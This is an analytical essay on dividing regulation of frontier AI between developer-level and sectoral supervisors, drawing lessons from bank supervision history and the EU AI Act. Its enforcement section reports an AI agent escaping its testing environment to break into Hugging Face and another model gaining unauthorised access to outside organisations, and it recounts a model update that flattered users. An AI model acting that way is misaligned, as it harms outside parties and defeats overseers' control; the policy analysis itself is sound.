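# Dividing oversight of frontier AI between regulators of developers and regulators of uses: lessons from bank supervision

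## How banking groups and AI models come to have several supervisors

An international bank is usually a group of companies, and no single authority supervises every part of it in every respect. Authorities in the country where the group has its head office supervise the group as a whole, while those in each country where it lends or takes deposits supervise at least some of its business there. Frontier AI has begun to pose a similar problem. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can serve as the base of many different products. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. A single frontier model can be used in a chatbot, at a bank's loan desk and in a hospital's triage tool, in many countries at once.

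Someone has to be responsible for how an AI model behaves in all its uses. That could be a central model regulator, which oversees developers and their models whatever people use them for. It could also be sectoral authorities, which each regulate one field such as banking, medicine or transport, or both kinds of regulator could share the task under agreed rules. Governments have not settled this question for AI, but bank supervisors have been working on a similar one for fifty years.

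### The parts of an international bank

If a bank based in Frankfurt opens a branch in London, the branch is legally part of the Frankfurt bank. A customer who deposits money there has lent it to the Frankfurt bank, and the branch has no capital of its own. If the bank sets up a subsidiary in London instead, it owns a separate British company with its own capital, accounts and licence. That company can fail while the parent survives, and the parent generally has no legal duty to rescue it. Many banking groups have both branches and subsidiaries.

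*Supervisory colleges* (2026), a chapter of guidance from the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, gives the standard definitions of who supervises what. Solo supervision covers a single legal entity. Consolidated supervision covers all the risks of a group together, wherever the group books them, and can include affiliates that are not banks. The home supervisor is the authority responsible for consolidated supervision, usually in the parent's country. A host supervisor oversees particular parts of a foreign group in its own territory. Home and host supervisors meet in a supervisory college, a standing group that shares information about one bank and coordinates work on it but usually does not make decisions.

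Each view misses some risks. A host supervisor that looks only at the London subsidiary may judge it sound without noticing that its biggest asset is a loan to a failing parent. A home supervisor that looks only at group totals may judge the group sound even though its cash is not in the country that needs it. A host that doubts whether help will come from abroad can resort to ring-fencing, which means requiring the foreign group to keep capital, cash or functions inside the host's territory.

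### Herstatt and the Concordat

Bank supervisors in different countries had very little contact with each other before the mid-1970s. A run of bank troubles in 1974 changed this, above all the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a fairly small bank that ranked 35th by size in West Germany. The German supervisor withdrew its licence on 26 June 1974, after it had lost heavily on foreign exchange. Business had closed for the day in Germany but not in New York, and several banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks never received the dollars due in return.

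*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) uses the Bank of England's files to describe the damage. New York banks held back their own payments until they received money, which nearly froze the city's clearing system. On two or three consecutive days, the system ran until one in the morning. The New York clearing house then let its members recall a payment until the next business morning. London banks in turn refused continental banks' payment orders that carried such conditions. Raising six-month deposits now took the merchant bank Schroders half a day instead of five minutes.

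Herstatt had a supervisor, which was using its own powers over a bank in its own country, but the harm still crossed borders through the payment system. According to the Basel Committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the main industrial economies, set up what became the committee at the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975.

The governors did not create an international supervisor. George Blunden of the Bank of England, the Committee's first chairman, explained why in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977), a talk to bankers. He called supervision "a jealously guarded national prerogative" and thought it inconceivable that countries would make the political commitment to give it up in the foreseeable future. National banking systems also differed too much for one method to suit them all. Britain had fewer than ten large domestic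 deposit banks, while the United States had 14,000 deposit banks confined to single states or smaller areas. So the Committee looked for gaps between national systems and helped supervisors get to know one another. Blunden reported that this had already helped in 1976, when a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed and supervisors in four countries handled it together with little disturbance to the markets.

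The Basel Committee first tried to divide the work in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), which soon became known as the "Concordat". The Committee kept it unpublished until March 1981; Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of conference papers from an Italian research institute, reprints it. The Concordat's basic aim was that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. It also distinguished liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what falls due today, from solvency, which is whether its assets exceed its debts.

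The host country's supervisor was primarily responsible for liquidity, because local units follow local practices and only a local authority can monitor their cash from day to day. Responsibility for solvency depended on legal form. The parent bank's supervisor was responsible for branches, because a branch has no solvency apart from that of the whole bank. The host supervisor was mainly responsible for subsidiaries, but the parent's supervisor still had to allow for what the Committee called the parent's "moral commitments", since in practice a bank that let a foreign subsidiary default would suffer for it. The host supervisor was also responsible for joint ventures, which are local banks with two or more parent institutions, because no other arrangement was practical.

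The Committee acknowledged that it could not draw clear-cut rules for every case. It also noted that, however supervisors divided the work, bank secrecy laws would often prevent a host from passing reports to the parent's supervisor. It suggested that countries change those laws over time, let parent supervisors inspect foreign units directly, or have the host inspect on the parent supervisor's behalf. The Concordat was not legally binding. According to the Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), it consisted of recommended guidelines that members undertook to work towards by whatever means they had.

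The 1975 text also did not require anyone to supervise a group as a whole. The Basel Committee added that principle in its revision, *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments (Concordat)* (1983). An explanatory note to a draft European directive, which Ente Luigi Einaudi also reprints, recorded that four of the ten member states, including West Germany, still had no provision for consolidated supervision.

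### The AI supply chain

A frontier model reaches the public through a chain of companies. The developer trains the model and either runs it itself or has a cloud host run it on the host's computers. A software company may adapt the model, by training it further or by adding instructions, data and tools, and sell the result to a bank or a hospital. The software company, the bank and the hospital are all deployers, meaning organisations that build a product on a model or use one in their own work. Users are the people who work with the product, such as loan officers and nurses. The product also affects other people, such as loan applicants and patients.

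The vocabulary is unsettled, which causes confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, "user" for the bank and "recipient" for the applicant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the three roles in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI: the model provider (the developer), the system provider (whoever supplies the finished product) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

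The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, and it can change the model itself. It knows much less about what happens when other firms use the model. In an example from Reed and colleagues, the developer can document biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt differ from those of using it in London.

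Contracts determine what the cloud host can see, and they change quickly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Developers cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention* as of November 2026, customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on Bedrock must agree that Amazon may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. In June, the same page required customers of certain models to let Amazon share the data with the developer. Security analysts at Securosis protested that regulated firms had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from developers. The company entitled to look at a bank's exchanges with the model thus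 changed within half a year, without any regulator's involvement.

A model's operator can also make its output worse without changing the model itself. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude noticed worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic traced them to three separate infrastructure bugs, in places such as request routing, on a service that ran across three hardware platforms. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on 17 September. An inspector who examined only the trained model would presumably have found nothing wrong.

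The company that adapts the model controls its own additions and can usually replace the model with another, but it depends on the developer's assurances about how the underlying model behaves. The bank or hospital knows best what the tool is for and how much its staff rely on it, and it can switch the tool off. But it may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the supply chain has already found. Reed and colleagues explain that companies may withhold such knowledge for commercial reasons or not realise that they have created a risk, and that some risks appear only when two companies' components are combined. A user sees one answer at a time and can accept or override it, while the applicant or patient may see only the decision.

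Different public authorities oversee different parts of this chain. In the EU, the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities generally enforce the rules on high-risk systems. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Some financial regulators may also directly oversee critical third parties, which are suppliers that a great many financial firms depend on. In a federal country such as the United States, federal law may also displace state law, which is called preemption. Federal law may set a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they cannot.

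### How far the likeness goes

The banking terms fit AI reasonably well, though not perfectly. The home supervisor would be the authority where the developer is based, and a host supervisor would be an authority in another jurisdiction where people use the model.

| Banking | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent bank | Developer | The parent owns its local units; the developer mostly sells access to customers |
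| Branch | The developer's own product abroad, such as its chatbot | A branch has a local office and staff; a chatbot needs neither |
| Subsidiary | Another company's product that runs on the model | The other company has its own owners and can often change models |
| Home supervisor | Authority where the developer has its base | Many countries are home to banks, very few to frontier developers |
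| Host supervisor | National or sectoral authority where people use the model | The model often arrives inside a domestic firm that the authority already regulates |
| Consolidated supervision | Oversight of one model across all its uses | A banking group can add up its own books; nobody in the AI chain sees every use |
| Solo supervision | Oversight of one product or one deployer | A change to the model can alter the product without any decision by the deployer |

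The authority that supervises a whole banking group is normally in the parent's country, but the authority that regulates an AI model may not be in the developer's. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established, and several of the leading developers are American. For those companies, the AI Office is a central model regulator but also a host supervisor, because they are based outside the EU.

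The comparison fails more seriously in three places, the most obvious of which is ownership. When a home supervisor wants something from a foreign subsidiary, it can press the parent, which appoints the subsidiary's board. A developer has no such power over a bank that buys its model, only its contracts and, if it runs the service, technical control over the model. The Concordat also relied on the parent's moral commitment to its subsidiaries, and a developer has no comparable stake in a hospital that uses its model. Law can partly make up for the lack of ownership. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified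 that the system should not be adapted in this way.

Unlike a bank, a model can also be copied, because it is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer can neither correct nor recall those copies. A home supervisor for such a model would have authority over a company that no longer controls the product. Oversight can be weaker even where a large host runs an openly released model. Amazon keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists four exceptions, including gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published.

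Bank supervisors have also had a common standard since 1988, capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of assets, weighted for risk, needs €8 billion of capital. The ratio has well-known faults, and the Basel Committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated the weights. Still, a host supervisor can ask a foreign bank for its ratio and know roughly what it means. AI has no agreed equivalent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate, and that the technical standard on accuracy sets no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. The lack of a common standard probably matters more for checking another authority's work than for dividing the work, since the Concordat came thirteen years before the capital ratio.

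### An invented example: one fault in three products

In a hypothetical case, a US developer's frontier model runs in three products. The first is the developer's own chatbot. The second is a loan assistant that a German bank built for its staff, using the model through a cloud host. The third is a triage tool that a French hospital bought from a software company that had adapted the model. All three products receive the developer's updates automatically.

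After one update, the model agrees too readily with whatever the person using it seems to think. The chatbot tells people who ask about a reckless plan that the plan is good. A loan officer who adds a favorable remark to an application gets a more favorable assessment. A nurse who suspects a pulled muscle gets a low urgency score for a patient who is having a heart attack.

The fault is realistic. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health. The fault appeared in OpenAI's own product, and the company could both see it and undo it.

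In the invented case, the signs of the problem are spread across several organizations. The developer reads complaints from chatbot users. The bank notices a slight rise in approvals, but the bad loans among them will take months to show. The hospital sees a few patients get worse in the waiting room and suspects a staff shortage. The cloud host may hold the bank's exchanges with the model, but it has no reason to question the bank's credit decisions. The developer could restore the old version in all three products within days if it understood how serious the problem was. The bank and the hospital could each switch off only their own tool. The German banking supervisor, the French health authorities, the AI Office and whichever American authority oversees the developer each have some claim to act, but so far none knows about more than one of the three products.

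## The case for one lead supervisor of the developer

In the hypothetical case, the developer made one change and three products went wrong. The bank, the hospital and their supervisors would each have to work back from a few odd results to a cause they cannot inspect. An authority that supervises the developer could instead ask the company what it changed, which tests it ran beforehand and which customers received the update, and could have it correct the model once for everybody.

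Hypothetical figures show how little one hospital's data may reveal. Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage tool, each with 500 emergency patients a month, and it normally gives a dangerously low score to 1% of them. A typical hospital then has five such errors a month. If the update raises the rate to 1.4%, the hospital has seven, which is well within normal monthly variation (the standard deviation is about 2.2). Across all 200 hospitals, errors rise from 1,000 to 1,400, with a standard deviation of about 32, so chance cannot plausibly explain the increase. But someone must first collect the hospitals' figures, and an authority that talks only to the developer will not have them.

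Supporters of a lead supervisor can add that some dangers arise inside the developer before any product exists. A thief may copy the model, or an employee may sabotage it, and no regulator of hospitals or banks would have a reason to check for either. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a single authority would not have to compete with dozens of others to hire them. Another argument, from banking, is that a company with several supervisors can arrange its affairs so that none of them sees its whole business.

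### The collapse of BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972 with backing from the ruler of Abu Dhabi and Bank of America. By the late 1980s it had offices in about 70 countries and reported assets of about $20 billion. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks. One, also registered in Luxembourg, ran the British branches and some others. The other, registered in the Cayman Islands, ran many of the branches in developing countries. Senior managers directed both banks largely from London.

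No authority supervised the whole group. The holding company was not a bank, so it fell outside ordinary bank supervision. Luxembourg's authority supervised the Luxembourg bank, although that bank did almost all its business abroad, and the Cayman authorities supervised the Cayman bank. The Bank of England oversaw the British branches as a host and looked to Luxembourg to judge the whole bank's solvency, much as the Concordat provided. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors.

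BCCI had lent enormous sums to one family's shipping group and lost heavily in financial markets. Its managers hid the losses by inventing loans, keeping some deposits off the books and moving money between the two banks and companies outside the group. A supervisor who saw only one side of such a transfer could not tell whether the other side was real.

Luxembourg's authority knew that its position as supervisor of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was weak and wanted Britain to take on more of the work, but the Bank of England did not want to become lead supervisor of such a group. In 1987, fifteen years after BCCI was founded, supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland formed a college of supervisors instead. The Cayman Islands, Hong Kong, France and the United Arab Emirates joined later.

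American prosecutors charged BCCI with laundering drug money in 1988, and it pleaded guilty in January 1990. That spring its auditors, Price Waterhouse, warned the Bank of England about false transactions. Supervisors accepted a rescue in which Abu Dhabi put in more money and took control. In March 1991 the Bank of England commissioned a report from Price Waterhouse. The report arrived in late June and described fraud on a vast scale. On 5 July 1991 the authorities in Luxembourg, Britain, the Cayman Islands and several other countries closed BCCI together. The depositors affected included many small businesses in Britain's Asian communities and the council of Scotland's Western Isles, which had £23 million on deposit.

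The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate. His *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992) criticised the Bank of England for relying too much on others and for not investigating BCCI as hard as its poor reputation warranted. Bingham recommended, among other things, that supervisors should be able to turn away a group whose structure prevents effective supervision. An EU directive of 1995 wrote this into law and required a bank to keep its head office in the country where it has its registered office.

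BCCI is strong evidence that some authority must be able to see a whole group, but weaker evidence that a single supervisor would have stopped the fraud. BCCI's managers lied to everyone, and the Bank of England had warnings it could have pursued with its existing powers. The case also shows that a lead supervisor chosen by registered address may lead in name only. The equivalent mistake for an AI developer would be to choose a lead authority that cannot reach the people who train and change the model.

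### The four Minimum Standards of 1992

A year after the closure, the Basel Committee responded with its Minimum Standards, which turned the Concordat's principles into conditions for operating abroad. The first standard was that every international bank and banking group should have a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision. To count as capable, the home supervisor needed reliable figures on the group's worldwide business, a way to check them, and the power to prevent corporate structures that defeat supervision.

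The second standard required a bank to get consent from both the host supervisor and its home supervisor before opening an office abroad. If a different authority supervised the banking group, that authority also had to consent. This gave the supervisors an occasion to consider how to divide their work. If the Concordat's usual division did not suit the bank, the host and home supervisors were to agree explicitly on who was best placed to lead.

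The third standard gave home supervisors the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices. Secrecy laws had often prevented this, and the Concordat had only suggested ways around them. Now a country that kept its secrecy laws risked having foreign supervisors forbid their banks from opening offices there.

The fourth standard let a host supervisor restrict a bank's operations, or refuse to let it open, if the supervisor judged that the bank did not meet one of the other standards. The host could also admit the bank and supervise the local business as if it stood alone. A country with a weak supervisor would thus keep its own banks from expanding freely abroad. The United States had already written a similar test into law in 1991. A foreign bank that wanted to open an office there generally had to show that its home authority supervised it comprehensively on a consolidated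 basis.

The Basel Committee therefore strengthened the lead supervisor partly by giving host supervisors protection against a bad one. Anyone who cites the 1992 standards in favour of a single supervisor for AI developers has to accept that protection too. A host supervisor for AI would have trouble applying the same test to a lead supervisor, because governments have not agreed on what a capable supervisor of a developer must be able to do.

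### Proposals for a supervisor of AI developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Peter Wills and published by the research organisation GovAI, starts from how bank supervisors work and defines supervision as a combination of information powers and discretion. Officials can read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff at any level without opening a formal investigation. They can then choose a response that fits what they find, from giving informal guidance to delaying a product launch.

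In Wills's scheme, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports from each company and spread good safety practice from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about new capabilities before the public did, and how developers use their own models internally. Wills wants the supervisor to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other matters to regulators that handle them better, so it would operate alongside sectoral authorities.

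Wills also warns that discretion can produce arbitrary decisions, that companies may not know what officials expect of them, and that an agency holding developers' secrets will attract hackers. Staff may also grow too deferential to an industry that could pay them far more. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that supervision is justified only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The last condition seems the hardest to establish for AI, because an AI supervisor would have nothing comparable to the agreed capital ratio that bank supervisors use alongside their discretion.

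In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) address the slightly different question of what should bring a company under the rules. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office before the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They would regulate the large companies at the frontier rather than particular models or uses. For example, the rules could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

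Their case against model-based rules begins with thresholds. Many proposals cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of how capable it is. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, was almost certainly trained with less computing than that, but it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models do better when they have more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations does not measure. The count is also hard to define, because regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

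Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also run dozens of small models together as a system more dangerous than any of them alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the developer to a bank, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve products one at a time because a pill rarely changes in this way after it leaves the factory.

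Their approach also avoids the question of when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its models. This suits the invented example, where the harmful update might be too small to count as a new model under a rule requiring review of each release.

They expect regulation of uses to miss dangers that users cannot detect and to burden many ordinary businesses. They do not reject it altogether, and their proposal excludes specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

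Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that with so few frontier developers this would be easy to spot. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers. They think the leading companies would still need oversight, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones. Their argument supports overseeing the company as a whole, but not necessarily by a single authority, because a spending threshold could trigger duties to several regulators as easily as to one.

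In the summer of 2026, the heads of two leading developers proposed institutions to oversee AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States.

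Hassabis's template is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that companies in the industry must join and pay for such a body. The body writes and enforces binding rules, but a government agency must approve the rules and can overrule the body. Thomas argues that this is the practical way to get expert staff, because Congress does not let civil servants earn the $1 million or so a year that good AI engineers command. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, for a similar body that would report to the SEC.

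Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept the form of the body but doubt that the plan secures its independence. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Most seats on FINRA's board are for public members (12 to 10, by Thomas's count), but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that these members' interests can shift towards the industry over time. They would have the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would not let AI companies' money influence the definition of a safe model.

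They also object that independence does little good without guaranteed access. Companies now give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would put multiyear funding and access, including access to unreleased models, in the same contract so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas would instead raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power, which would dilute any single developer's influence.

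Amodei's agency seems likely to get better access to developers than Hassabis's body would in its voluntary phase, since a developer that needs permission to release a model has good reason to grant access. Neither plan would do much for the hospital in the invented example, because a model that agrees too readily with a nurse could easily pass a test for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities.

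### How EU law divides the work

The EU has gone further than these proposals and put one authority in charge of general-purpose models by law. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on these models. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks.

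*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how European Commission officials can examine a model. They can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model, at any level available to the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their tests. Outside experts may do the testing if they are independent of the developer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. At least in law, the powers to examine models meet the objection about access that Nguyen and colleagues raise against a voluntary body.

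The European Union's AI Office could already supervise an AI system, meaning a finished product, if one company had developed both the system and its underlying model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, refined and widened this remit. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over such systems, including those where the system and model come from different companies in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. For these systems it can inspect premises in the EU, demand explanations from staff, make a company's promises binding and impose fines.

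The AI Office's exclusive remit follows ownership, as consolidated supervision does in banking. A developer cannot escape the AI Office by moving its chatbot into a sister company. But a product that an unrelated company builds on the same model falls outside that remit, however heavily it depends on the model, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine.

Even when the model and the system come from the same group, the amendment leaves four kinds of system to national authorities:

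- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

According to the preamble, national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, in particular where specific sectoral supervision exists. Organisations that only use a system also remain under national supervision, unless they belong to the same group as its maker. If a bank bought a hiring tool directly from a developer, a national authority would therefore supervise how the bank used the tool, and the AI Office would supervise how the developer made it.

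Several procedures connect the AI Office with national authorities. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is a long wait when a developer can introduce a fault in an afternoon. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts or recalls a system in that country. The European Commission's *Article 75*, a consolidated text of the main provision, also keeps an older procedure for obtaining information. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

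### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

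The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, recalls a very cooperative approach before August, whereas in the requests the office assumed that companies already had their documents in order. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems.

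Two incidents from the summer were the first real test. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman had said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

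By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings might begin that month or in January.

Such a case would face a legal obstacle. Lawyers told journalists that the Act's research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The dispute may therefore depend on whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the model breaks out and attacks a real company. If the lawyers are right, the EU's central regulator has no authority under the Act over much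 of what happens inside a developer before release, which is where Wills, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, see the greatest need for a regulator.

### The invented example under EU law

The AI Office supervises the American developer's model, and responsibility for the three products divides as follows.

| Product | Who built the system | Who supervises the builder under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The developer | AI Office |
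| Loan assistant | The German bank | German financial supervisor |
| Triage tool | A software company | National authority, in the builder's home country or in France |

If the bank had instead bought a finished loan assistant from the developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer as the assistant's maker, and the German supervisor would oversee only the bank's use of it. If the developer had built the triage tool, a national authority would still be responsible for it as long as it counted as a medical device. Since the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, the German and French authorities would have to rely mainly on banking and medical law.

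Of these authorities, only the AI Office could examine the update itself. It could demand the developer's test results, run its own tests and compare the old version with the new one. Its power to order a correction is less certain, because the Act's strictest duties for models concern systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, and a tendency to agree with people might not qualify. For an ordinary chatbot, the Act mainly imposes transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine.

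The AI Office would also have to hear about the fault. Chatbot users might complain to it, and the software company could use the new reporting channel if it suspected the model. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but this developer does not know that patients are getting worse in a French waiting room. A report to the AI Office also might not reach the countries concerned. When the AI Office receives an incident report about a high-risk system in its remit, the amendment requires it to inform the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If an American developer had its representative in Ireland, the AI Office would notify the Irish authority.

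## The case for leading from the sectors where models are used

An AI Office expert testing the faulty update in the invented example might well notice that the model now agreed with people more often. How much that matters depends on what people use the model for. Too much agreement does little harm in a conversation about films, but a patient can die if the model agrees with a nurse's mistaken guess. American bank regulators take the same view of banks' models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), similar models may carry different risks at two banks, and even a sound model becomes risky if a bank misuses it.

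Supporters of sectoral leadership argue that judging what is safe takes specialist knowledge. Suppose a hospital triage tool has two settings, and 20 of every 1,000 patients are having a heart attack. The cautious setting misses one of the 20 and wrongly marks 150 other patients as urgent. The other setting misses four and wrongly marks 50. The cautious setting is safer only if the extra false alarms don't fill the department and delay care for real emergencies. A medical authority can draw on clinical evidence about that trade-off, but a model regulator would have to get this expertise from someone else.

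Lending has its own standards. Since the 1970s, American law has required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons. A bank could therefore break the law by using a model that predicts defaults very accurately, if nobody at the bank can explain why an applicant was refused.

Sectoral authorities also exist already. A bank supervisor has examiners who know the bank, can order it to stop using a tool, and can rely on decades of court decisions about how far its powers go. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, but a bank that lends recklessly based on a model's output is already answerable to its supervisor. The AI Act's exceptions for medical devices and some financial systems reflect similar thinking.

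### Functional regulation in American banking

The United States wrote a version of this position into banking law with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Since the 1930s, American law had largely kept commercial banks apart from securities firms, and it also restricted banks' links with insurers. In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, used a temporary exemption to merge with Travelers, which owned an insurer and a securities firm. The new group, Citigroup, would have had to sell businesses if Congress had not changed the law.

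Congress allowed such groups and divided their oversight by activity, an approach called functional regulation. Bank regulators continued to oversee the group's banks, the SEC its stockbroking, and the states its insurance companies. The Federal Reserve became the umbrella supervisor, responsible for the holding company at the top and for risks to the group as a whole.

The Act limited the Federal Reserve's powers as umbrella supervisor, an arrangement bankers called "Fed-lite". The Federal Reserve had to rely as far as possible on reports that a securities or insurance unit had already given to its own regulator. It could examine the unit itself only for specific reasons, such as reasonable cause to believe that the unit posed a material risk to a bank in the group. It could not set capital requirements for a unit that met its own regulator's requirements. Before taking action against a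 securities or insurance unit, it generally had to find that action against the bank would not be enough.

There were good reasons for this, since a stockbroker inside a banking group would face the same rules as an independent competitor and would not have to satisfy two regulators with different ideas about capital. But the boundaries were hard to draw. The Act also ended banks' blanket exemption from the rules for stockbrokers, and regulators took until 2007 to settle which securities business a bank could still do under bank supervision alone.

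Some risks also crossed the boundaries. Citigroup's securities arm assembled complicated mortgage investments, and its bank promised to buy the short-term debt that financed some of them if other investors stopped buying it. Those investors stopped in late 2007, and Citigroup had to take about $25 billion of the debt onto its own books. A regulator that looked at only one of the two businesses would have seen little danger, because the securities arm was earning fees and the bank seemed unlikely to have to keep its promise.

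The large independent investment banks had no umbrella supervisor because they were not part of bank holding companies. The SEC tried to fill the gap in 2004 with a voluntary programme to supervise whole groups. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and called it fundamentally flawed because firms could opt out.

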